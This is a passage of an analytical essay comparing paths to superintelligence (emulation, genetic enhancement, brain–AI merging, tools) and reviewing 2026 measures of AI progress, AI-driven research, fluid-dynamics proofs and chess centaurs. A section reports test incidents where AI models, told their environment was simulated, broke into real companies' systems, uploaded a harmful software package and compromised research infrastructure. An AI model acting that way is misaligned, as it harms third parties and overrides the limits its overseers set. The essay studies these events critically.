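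People who are more pessimistic about AI have more reason to want emulations. Salamon reported in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that in an informal poll in 2009, the vast majority of participants at a workshop thought emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI. Participants at a 2011 workshop held by the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave roughly a 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first. Someone that pessimistic might put the risk at 86 per cent for direct AI, 90 per cent for neuromorphic AI, 10 per cent for emulation and 60 per cent for the later transition from emulation to AI. On those figures, pursuing emulation first would be safer if p, the chance that it leads to neuromorphic AI instead, is below about 0.85.

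According to the online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, the 2011 group nevertheless guessed that humanity should not speed up emulation technology, because the technology would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. Wei Dai, who took part in the discussion, asked whether the same reasoning was also an argument against speeding up ordinary AI research, and the institute's side said it was.

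Kenzi Amodei thought Bostrom underrated the downsides of waiting. Grace recorded her objection for the reading group. It concerned computer hardware rather than emulation. Bostrom held that faster hardware was probably bad, partly because it would bring AI sooner, and he judged the other risks of the present period to be low by comparison. Amodei replied with an argument known as the Great Filter. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no sign of a civilisation that has spread through space, so some step between a star and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations like ours. Amodei argued that this is unlikely to be a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. She concluded that other dangers, including unknown ones that come before AI, deserve more attention.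 She also doubted Bostrom's suggestion that existing computers were good enough for most of what helps people communicate and deliberate, since people in the 1800s could have made the same mistake about their machines.

The Great Filter argument is shaky. The hard step may be the origin of life, which is already behind us, and one reader pointed out that an AI might destroy its makers and then stay at home. But the harm done by delay matters whether or not the Great Filter is the right way to estimate it. Suppose emulation takes 30 years longer to arrive than direct AI, and other catastrophes have a 0.2 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance of a catastrophe during those 30 years is then 5.8 per cent, and developing emulation first is safer only if p is below about 0.13. People whom better technology would have saved also die during the delay, and Bostrom accepted that anyone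 who cares only about people now alive has reason to favour speed.

The calculation also assumes that emulation research can finish before ordinary AI arrives. If ordinary AI has a 95 per cent chance of arriving first whatever neuroscientists do, the greatest possible benefit from emulation shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to 0.3. Given AI's progress since 2014, this is probably the biggest correction to the calculation.

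### Eth's three routes

Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared the same three kinds of AI and preferred emulation. His graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain is shaped like a J. AI built from scratch is at the left, with middling safety. A system that resembles the brain a little is less safe because it is messier, which makes it harder for its makers to give it the goals they want. A system that resembles the brain very closely is safer than AI built from scratch because it has human values. Eth based the curve on argument rather than data.

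He thought mistakes in an emulation would also be easier to survive. Brains tolerate small disturbances, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies. Even a malicious emulation would probably not take over the world at once, since none of the seven billion beings who already had human intelligence had managed it. This last point is less reassuring than it sounds, because an emulation, unlike any of those people, could be copied a million times, as employers copy workers in Hanson's scenario.

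Eth agreed with Bostrom that the later shift to AI built from scratch would be the greater danger, but he thought emulations were the right people to handle it. He expected that the public would probably insist on scanning people of unusual intelligence and good character. Because the copies would run fast, they could also supply much more of the examples and feedback from which an AI might learn human values. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gave a simpler reason for trusting copies of decent people. If humans can make good decisions about the future, so can faithful copies of them, and if humans cannot, no other plan that relies on human judgement will work either.

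The safety of emulation depends heavily on who is copied, and Eth admitted that the market might make that choice instead of the public. Employers would then copy whoever was most profitable, and those copies might soon outnumber any decent people scanned earlier. Hanson expected such workers to be patient, careful and law-abiding, which would help, but he also expected them to live in a fiercely competitive economy, where firms might see safeguards on AI as an unnecessary expense.

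Eth preferred emulation, but he thought speeding it up was worthwhile only if doing so did not also raise the chance that neuromorphic AI would come first. He therefore recommended working on tiny probes that could record chemical and electrical activity inside a living brain, down to parts of single cells. He argued that an emulation probably needs that detail, while neuromorphic AI can do without it, so the probes would help emulation more.

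The probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake AI built from scratch, which would be a change for the worse. Eth answered that neuromorphic AI and emulation would probably arrive close together, so a small change in timing could reverse their order, while AI built from scratch would probably arrive much earlier or much later than either. This reasoning works if brain-based methods are well ahead, but AI built from scratch is now well ahead, so the probes are unlikely to change which comes first.

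### Half-finished emulations

Some people who would welcome a finished emulation think that research towards one does net harm. Their argument extends Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI. Over many years, scientists will learn to imitate single neurons, then some circuits, then some of the ways in which circuits learn, before they can emulate a whole brain. Any of these that contributes to human intelligence could also be useful to AI companies, which will have more money and engineers than emulation projects. A finished emulation might do a great deal of good, but these critics think a project is far more likely to stall partway, after AI companies have taken what they need from it.

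Researchers might try to avoid this in several ways, but all of them have problems. A secret project would have to keep hundreds of specialists quiet for years. Researchers could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but in practice they would have to test small pieces and build models of neurons, and others could use that work. They could also copy only the fast electrical signals and leave out the slow chemical changes by which a brain learns. The result might resemble a person for half a minute, but it could not form a lasting memory or develop a new idea, so it would be of little use for solving hard problems.

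Filling gaps with machine learning creates a different danger. If scientists cannot measure how some part of the brain works, they can train a substitute until the whole system performs well. But it is easier to find a substitute that makes the system capable than one that makes it human. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that the structures beneath the cortex, which strongly influence what people want and feel, will be harder to model than the cortex because their physiology varies more. A project could therefore reproduce human reasoning first and rely on guesses for human values and feelings.

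This is a strong argument against assuming that an emulation will be as kind as its original. Its claim about net harm is less secure, because it depends on how much AI companies still have to learn from the brain. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, and each advance made without it leaves less that is useful to learn. Mapping a brain's wiring may also be fairly harmless if the map does not show how the brain learns. But the AI progress that makes emulation research less dangerous also makes an emulation less likely to arrive in time to help, which weakens the case for the research.

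### Making people cleverer first

Enhancing living people starts with a complete human brain, so it avoids the problem of the half-finished copy. In 2014 Bostrom called enhancement perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He expected enhanced people to build superintelligent machines sooner and then fall behind them, but he still thought it better on balance for more competent people to oversee the transition.

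Yudkowsky doubted in 2008 that augmentation could beat AI, but he has since become one of augmentation's main supporters. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to superintelligent AI development. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online material, they describe human enhancement as the most promising thing to do after such a halt, though they also want other approaches tried. They don't think enhancement raises a serious control problem, because a modestly cleverer person has much the same brain and emotions as everyone else, while an AI may differ enormously from people even if engineers have trained it to sound human.

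Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, made a longer case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* in November 2025. He began by arguing that making everyone less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. He conceded that this is no proof. His first premise is also the point in dispute. Someone who thinks brilliant engineers are the source of the danger may well believe that a world with fewer of them would be safer, since it would have longer to prepare.

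His better argument is that intelligence helps more with making AI safe than with making it powerful. People can build a powerful AI by trying things until something works. But if a mistake with a superintelligent one would kill everybody, they have to get safety right the first time, and that takes foresight and theory. Suppose dangerous AI is 10 years away and a reliable method of controlling it is 20 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of all research, the dangerous AI arrives in 5 years and the method in 10, so the dangerous AI still comes first. To reverse the order, enhancement has to speed up safety work more than twice as much as it speeds up other AI research. That is possible, because much recent progress in AI has come from larger computers and more experiments, which a cleverer researcher can't speed up very much, but nobody has measured the difference.

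Genetic intelligence augmentation begins with variants that people already carry. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many of these variants to predict a trait. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an existing score explains more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about one third. If scientists could produce an embryo whose score was 10 standard deviations above average, its expected IQ would be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, above average. They could reach such a score by editing cells, or by selecting repeatedly among cells or chromosomes.

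This calculation assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range in which anyone has observed them. Even then, the result is less than half of the essay's goal of having many people 7 standard deviations above average, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. Another obstacle is that eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes become active, and scientists cannot yet reliably give an engineered cell the marks it needs to develop into a healthy child. Editing genes in adult brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but the essay gives an optimistic ceiling of 2 or 3 standard deviations, partly because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood.

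Value drift is a smaller danger here than with emulation, since the child grows up with a human brain in a human family, but it is still possible. If a simple change made people cleverer without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. Some drawbacks no longer matter, such as needing more food, but others might affect temperament or concern for other people, and parents would find out years later. The child cannot consent, and nobody can decide in advance how the child will use the added intelligence. If a programme produced a thousand brilliant people to make AI safe, two hundred of them might be working for AI companies twenty years later because they find the work interesting.

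Benson-Tilsen's answer to the worry about unequal access depends on enhancement becoming widely available. He argued that wide access would strengthen the majority who do not want dangerous AI and help them restrain the few who are willing to build it. If only a small group can get enhancement, that group may escape society's rories or drift away from its morals. A treatment that starts in expensive private clinics would at first reach only a small group. A government could pay for everyone's treatment, but it would then be asking all parents to accept the most politically contentious method of enhancement that the *Overview* discusses.

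The most direct objection to cognitive enhancement is that cleverer people will build dangerous AI sooner. The reading group discussion *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?* records that Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected enhancement to be bad for roughly this reason, and pointed out that being clever is different from being rational. Benson-Tilsen replied that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, solving that problem itself requires more brainpower. He also thought that cleverer leaders of AI companies would see the danger more vividly and stop, as a doctor recoils from a used needle because she understands infection.

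That reply overestimates how much understanding the danger would restrain people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that the bad case for advanced AI was "lights out for all of us", and he continued to develop it. A leader may believe that stopping alone would only let somebody less careful take the lead. More intelligence could help rivals design an agreement, but it does not remove their reason to distrust each other.

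Children take about twenty years to grow up, so genetic enhancement can come first only if governments hold back AI for decades. It is therefore best understood as a way to use the time such a pause would provide.

### Joining with the machines

Altman and Elon Musk, like Bryan Johnson, have argued that people should merge with AI to avoid being left behind. Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly for this purpose. In a 2017 blog post, Altman wrote that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or work out a successful merge. A bootloader is a small program that runs only when a computer starts up.

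Merging with AI can mean several very different things. Altman has suggested that a merge might begin with close friendship with a chatbot, and told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the full version would be uploading our brains into the cloud. An implant that connects a living brain to an AI falls between these. Eth described one version in which the AI supplies the intelligence and the person supplies the wishes, acting as the AI's limbic system, the part of the brain most associated with emotion and motivation.

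People who only tell an AI what they want have weak control over it. An engineer who has to approve an AI's plan for a power grid might need ten minutes to read it and three hours to check whether it is safe. An implant that put the plan into her head instantly would save only the ten minutes. She would still need three hours to check the plan, and if she skipped the check, the implant would only have helped her approve it sooner. When a system reasons better than its user, the user lacks the ability to judge its reasoning, and a faster link does not provide that ability.

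The link could also reduce her control. To help her think, the implant has to send signals into her brain as well as out of it. An AI that could influence what she noticed or how confident she felt would be harder to overrule than one on a screen, because she might not be able to tell its conclusions from her own. Any company that could update the software would have some of the same power.

Bostrom was sceptical of implants for more practical reasons, summarised in *SRG 4*, an earlier post from the reading group. Surgery is risky, and eyes and ears already get information into the brain very well. Other things probably limit the brain anyway. He also doubted that people could download knowledge from one another, since each brain represents concepts in its own way. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Shulman, doubt that people could keep pace with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with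 AI?*, another supplement to their book, adds a worry similar to the one about emulation. If scientists began to decode how the brain stores information, AI researchers might exploit their unfinished results first.

Byrnes had not seen anyone describe a merge in plausible detail. He distinguished two hopes for enhanced brains. The first is that they might help for a while by working out what to do about AI, in which case every small gain is useful. The second is that they might remain the most powerful minds in the world, which would require somebody to stop everyone else from building better machines without brains. Advocates of the merge usually want the second result but do not explain how they would stop others from building such machines.

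Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, attacked the idea of merging with AI on political grounds. On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and Torres quoted this alongside Altman's earlier remarks about humanity designing its own descendants. Torres asked who would own the computers running digital minds and who would be allowed to join them, and expected the rich to keep everyone else out. Torres would also class uploaded minds as a new species, "digital posthumans", because they would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories. On this view, their survival would not be the same as ours.

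Some of this is speculation. Torres is certain that the owners of the technology would exclude the masses, but Hanson's economic analysis suggests that employers would gladly copy any worker who made them money. That prospect is hardly more comforting, and it makes the question of ownership more pressing, because a person whose mind runs on rented hardware can die if she falls behind on the rent. The argument about species also depends on what people hope to preserve. Someone who wants her memories and projects to continue may accept a digital successor, while someone who wants a future for human families and bodies has no reason to call that survival. Altman's two statements could both be sincere if the tools are meant to lead to the merge, but people who use the tools have not thereby agreed to merge.

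### Better tools and human judgement

The safety case for the new-tools view is that people who use AI to learn new ways of thinking still understand the situation and decide what to do. A person who comes to distrust a tool can stop using it. Mistakes should also be easier to catch. A hospital that relies on an AI's diagnosis may not notice for months that the program has gone wrong, but a doctor who has learned from an AI to see a new pattern in the scans can tell when the pattern isn't there. This argument fits Bostrom's preference for builders who know what they are doing. Some of the most valuable new tools would show people how an AI reaches its answers.

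The case depends on people really understanding, which is harder to achieve than putting a picture on a screen. The *Overview* is doubtful about methods that support thinking from outside, because nobody can observe thinking directly. A technique that works for one person is therefore hard to examine, correct and pass on to others. Understanding can also help people build dangerous AI. Wei Dai mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because he thought it would help the builders of dangerous AI as much as the builders of safe AI. A tool that lets engineers see inside a model may help them remove a harmful goal or make the model more powerful.

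The main weakness is that giving some people better tools doesn't stop others from building autonomous systems. Byrnes raised this objection to a related plan, in which AI helpers do what their human supervisors want. He argued that somebody may accidentally or deliberately build an autonomous AI that seeks power, and he was strongly pessimistic about whether people with helpers could defend themselves against it. People who understand their tools would face the same problem.

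Competition would put pressure on careful users too, for the reason Hanson gave about jobs. If one trading firm checks every decision its AI makes and another lets its AI act within a second, the second firm will usually get the better price. Byrnes warned that people can hide from themselves the conflict between supervision and speed. They imagine AI under close human supervision when asked about safety, then imagine it working at superhuman speed when later asked about its benefits. They do not notice that a supervisor who understands every step would slow it down.

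Laws could protect firms that human review slows down by requiring it of all firms, just as they already require lorry drivers to rest. Regulators would need to know whether reviewers had understood a decision or merely clicked to approve it. New tools might help them find out, but legislators would have to pass the law first.

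## Measurements of AI progress and of the human share in it

On the machines-only view, machines should keep getting better at solving problems and should need less help from people as they do. Researchers can try to measure both trends. Much evidence supports the first. The second is harder to test, because the best evidence comes from inside the companies that build the models, and they publish only some of it.

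### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, rates them by how long their tasks would take a person. It works out how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

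chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and a model may finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 it had doubled about every seven months.

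A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so a manager can't leave it to do 27 hours of work unsupervised. If b is 1, its success rate reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours, and 95 per cent only on tasks of up to about 1.4 hours.

The estimates are also rough. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and largely because of this the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, though the model had not changed. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR's best estimate was 320 minutes, within a range from 170 to 729. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists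 on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Even a perfect measurement would not show how much capability each increase represents. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two may be a smaller improvement than doubling it from 16 to 32, or a larger one. The horizon's exponential growth therefore does not show that intelligence has grown exponentially.

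The choice of tasks matters more for the machines-only view. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined several measures and found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics. In both fields, companies can train models by having a computer check their answers and rewarding the correct ones. Progress may have been slower on other tasks.

Records of real work inside the laboratories suggest that agents (models that act on their own over many steps) can handle only much shorter tasks there than on METR's tests. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The best public models succeed about as often on METR's 27-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) made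 a similar comparison using the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. He estimated that projections from METR's data were 33 times too long for OpenAI's agents and 41 times too long for Google's. His figures put the length inside OpenAI at about 12 minutes.

Some of this gap arises because researchers give agents vague requests, and sometimes tasks that turn out to be impossible, while METR makes sure that its tasks have solutions. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23 per cent since March, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks it had risen from 13 per cent to 35. But researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise. Naam's figures are the better guide to how much an agent can do unaided in an office today, while METR's are better for comparing models from different years because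 the tasks change less.

### Whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

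That is a rise from one project in forty to two in five within 13 months, on work much more varied than METR's. The index also uses human judges, whereas METR relies mostly on automatic checks, so the index can cover work with no single right answer. Its all-or-nothing scoring probably exaggerates the trend. An agent that produces nine-tenths of a good animation but spoils the ending fails the project, so agents in 2025 may have been more capable than 2.5 per cent suggests, and part of the later jump may come from finishing projects they had nearly managed before.

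A client could not replace two freelancers in five with an agent that scores 41.3 per cent, because somebody still has to check every result to find the good ones, and the other three projects in five need repair or a new start. Freelance projects also come with a brief clear enough for a stranger to follow, so the agent's score depends partly on a person having already decided what to make and why.

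Jobs inside an organisation often lack such a brief. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

### How much of AI research AI does

For the machines-only view, the most important job is AI research. AI companies now publish several measures of how much AI contributes to it, and the measures closer to actual progress give smaller numbers. The table gives three from Anthropic.

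| What someone measured | Comparison | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 with 2024 | 8 times |
| Output, by research staff's own estimate | March 2026, with AI and without | 4 times |
| Rate of improvement on benchmarks | Since October 2025 with the period before | 1.9 times |

The top two figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. It also thinks the 130 people it polled in March somewhat overestimated how much Claude helped them.

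METR estimated the last figure after getting unusual access to the company's internal data, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI gives the range of uncertainty as 1.5 to 2.8 times. Because this was not a controlled experiment, the hiring, computer purchases and changes in methods at Anthropic over the same period could also have sped up its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

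The three figures cover different periods, but we would expect a drop like this from the earlier calculation about human bottlenecks. An engineer with eight times as much code still has to decide what to test and wait for the experiments to finish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a more alarming conclusion from METR's assessment, in which METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. The finding counts against the view that recursive self-improvement (RSI) will soon stall. It doesn't show that each round of improvement will be larger than the last, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

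OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. Agents did more of every kind of research work than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. People's remaining role was mostly to set priorities and judge results, though they also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

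Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a way of tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. A rise in this share therefore does not mean that people have left the process, though each may be supervising much more of it.

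Anthropic had a group of Claude agents research how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance by itself and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. In about a week, two people found methods that closed 23 per cent of the gap. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rule, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

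Models may also be getting better at choosing what to do next in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared their answers with what the researcher did. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The result shows that models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than researchers', because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly.

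The models did worse on other tests of judgement. METR asked them to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, could fully automate AI research, though it was a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers.

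Anthropic argues that great ideas in AI come years apart, that most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this work well. If that is right, AI research would go much faster even if people kept making all the important choices.

How much faster AI could progress depends partly on computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms, more than larger computers, had driven the recent growth in what models can do. He added that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, less than outsiders usually assumed. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could improve a long way before it needed a new factory. But Kaplan still called computing power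 perhaps the most important resource, and researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Ten thousand AI agents would have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

### Two proofs about fluids

Two mathematical results from the autumn of 2026 concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

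Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how thick the fluid is) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The fluid can't be compressed, which adds the condition ∇ · u = 0. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth forever or can "blow up" and reach infinite speed in a finite time.

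On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, which the official statement of the problem allows. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of blowup with no outside force, which they had produced with a great deal of help from AI.

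The result without a force is stronger because it also covers the case where a force is allowed, since zero is a smooth force. A proof that relies on a force doesn't show that an unforced fluid can blow up. If a force is allowed, one can start with any flow that blows up, put it into the equation and calculate the force it would need. That force usually becomes infinite too, so the difficulty is finding a flow whose infinities cancel enough to keep the force smooth. Without a force, they have to cancel completely.

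The two projects seem to have divided the work differently. At OpenAI, people built the system and gave it the problem, and the agents produced the proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge were specialists using AI on a problem of their own, as Licklider had hoped people would. But "heavily AI-assisted" could mean that they had the main idea and the machine did the calculations, or that the roles were almost reversed.

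A dispute over credit, which public statements have not settled, also makes OpenAI's share uncertain. *Live Science* reported in September that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours show how fast agents can carry out a plan that somebody else had already worked out. They would be much better evidence for the machines-only view if the agents also found the plan, as OpenAI's account implies.

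For the new-tools view, it matters more whether mathematicians now think about fluids differently. The mathematician Terence Tao described the November results in a post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). He reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge, with Matei Coiculescu, had also proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, and that both proofs exist in a form a computer can check. A checked proof leaves no real doubt that a theorem is true, but a reader can verify every step without understanding why it is true or learning anything to use on another problem.

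Mathematicians have certainly gained new theorems from the fluid proofs, and they may also have gained a new concept. The same group succeeded with two different equations, which suggests a method that transfers. The quarrel over credit is also evidence of such a method, since people can argue about who had it first only if they can recognise it in two different proofs. But a method that specialists recognise is not yet a concept that other people think with. Feynman's diagrams became one when physicists who had not invented them began using them for their own calculations. A few weeks is too short a time for that to have happened with the fluid proofs.

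People also have a lot more checking to do. In October OpenAI released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Human readers have to find such mistakes when a proof has no version that a computer can check, and agents can write manuscripts much faster than people can read them.

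### Models that broke into real systems

Several companies found in 2026 that models they were testing had acted outside the test. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a harmful software package to a public code library. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

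Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases and concluded that the models had behaved badly, not just made mistakes. They had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment. The assessment did not include another incident, reported by British government testers, and four cases can't show how models behave in general.

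Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender (2026) objected to this description of such events in *「超知能」近づく？*, an article in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that the hacking incidents were security failures, and that talk of "rogue" models shifts blame from the makers to their product. They are right that people told the models to attack something and then failed to contain them, but the models' behaviour still matters. A human tester who noticed that the target was a real company would be expected to stop, and a business that gives agents long tasks has to rely on them to do the same.

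The incidents are better evidence that a capable system will carry an instruction with poorly defined limits too far before anyone notices than they are for the most frightening version of the machines-only view, in which machines pursue aims of their own. The evidence for that version is weak because the models were trying to finish the task they had been given.

In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised the infrastructure it uses for research. It shut down part of the system and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August, after signs that a model called Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, it restricted where researchers could run it. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. Limits on a single model may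 therefore make research safer without slowing it much.

### Why productivity has not followed

American productivity is not growing unusually fast, even if machines can do two-fifths of a set of freelance projects. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year before, which is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. That figure includes every cause of growth, so the contribution of AI could be much smaller, or could be making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

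Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up 4 per cent of all working hours. The same output then takes 98 hours instead of 100, a one-time productivity gain of 2 per cent. If firms take four years to adopt the tools, the gain is half a percentage point a year. A benchmark score can rise from 2.5 per cent to 41.3 per cent in the meantime, because it measures what the best model can do on the day of the test, while productivity depends on what millions of firms have so far done with older models.

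Time saved can also overstate the value produced. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But the company had never thought the work worth four years of an engineer's salary, or it would have hired one. The fixes were worth something, but probably much less than that salary. The proofs about fluids count for even less in the statistics, since nobody sells them.

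Checking AI output reduces the productivity gain, as it does in research, and so does the work that agents fail to finish. These losses should fall if models become more reliable, and firms will reorganise around tools they trust. The gap between capability and productivity is therefore easy to explain in 2026, but it would be much harder to explain if it lasted. At the present rate, METR's time horizon would double ten times in the next three years. If productivity were still growing by 2 per cent a year by then, the most likely reason would be that the tests had left out most of what makes work difficult.

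## How people fared in chess and Go after machines overtook them

Chess programs have been stronger than the best people for about twenty years, and Go programs for about ten. Tournament players record every move, and today's programs can grade each one, so researchers can see what happened to human play after machines passed it. Few other kinds of skilled work offer such a record. The programs' effect on human play is still hard to isolate, because most professionals got them at about the same time, which leaves few players without them for comparison.

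Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, reviewed 84 chess studies and distinguished human improvement from human-AI synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Writers often confuse these two benefits, but evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. In chess, the synergy ended, but people kept improving.

### Teams of people and chess programs

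In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a computer. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, and he later explained that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculation. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history on a personal website, the best human partners' main skill was making the program look more deeply at lines it would otherwise have neglected.

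A 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament was open to people, programs and teams of both, known as centaurs. Two amateurs who ran several programs at once finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters. *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a worse process. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) counts eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008 and reports that centaurs consistently won, although the programs were already stronger than people.

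The human partners probably knew less about chess than these results suggest. A team could use several programs, which gave it some of its advantage. According to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the person usually decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed, and added little chess judgement. That would explain how amateurs could beat grandmasters.

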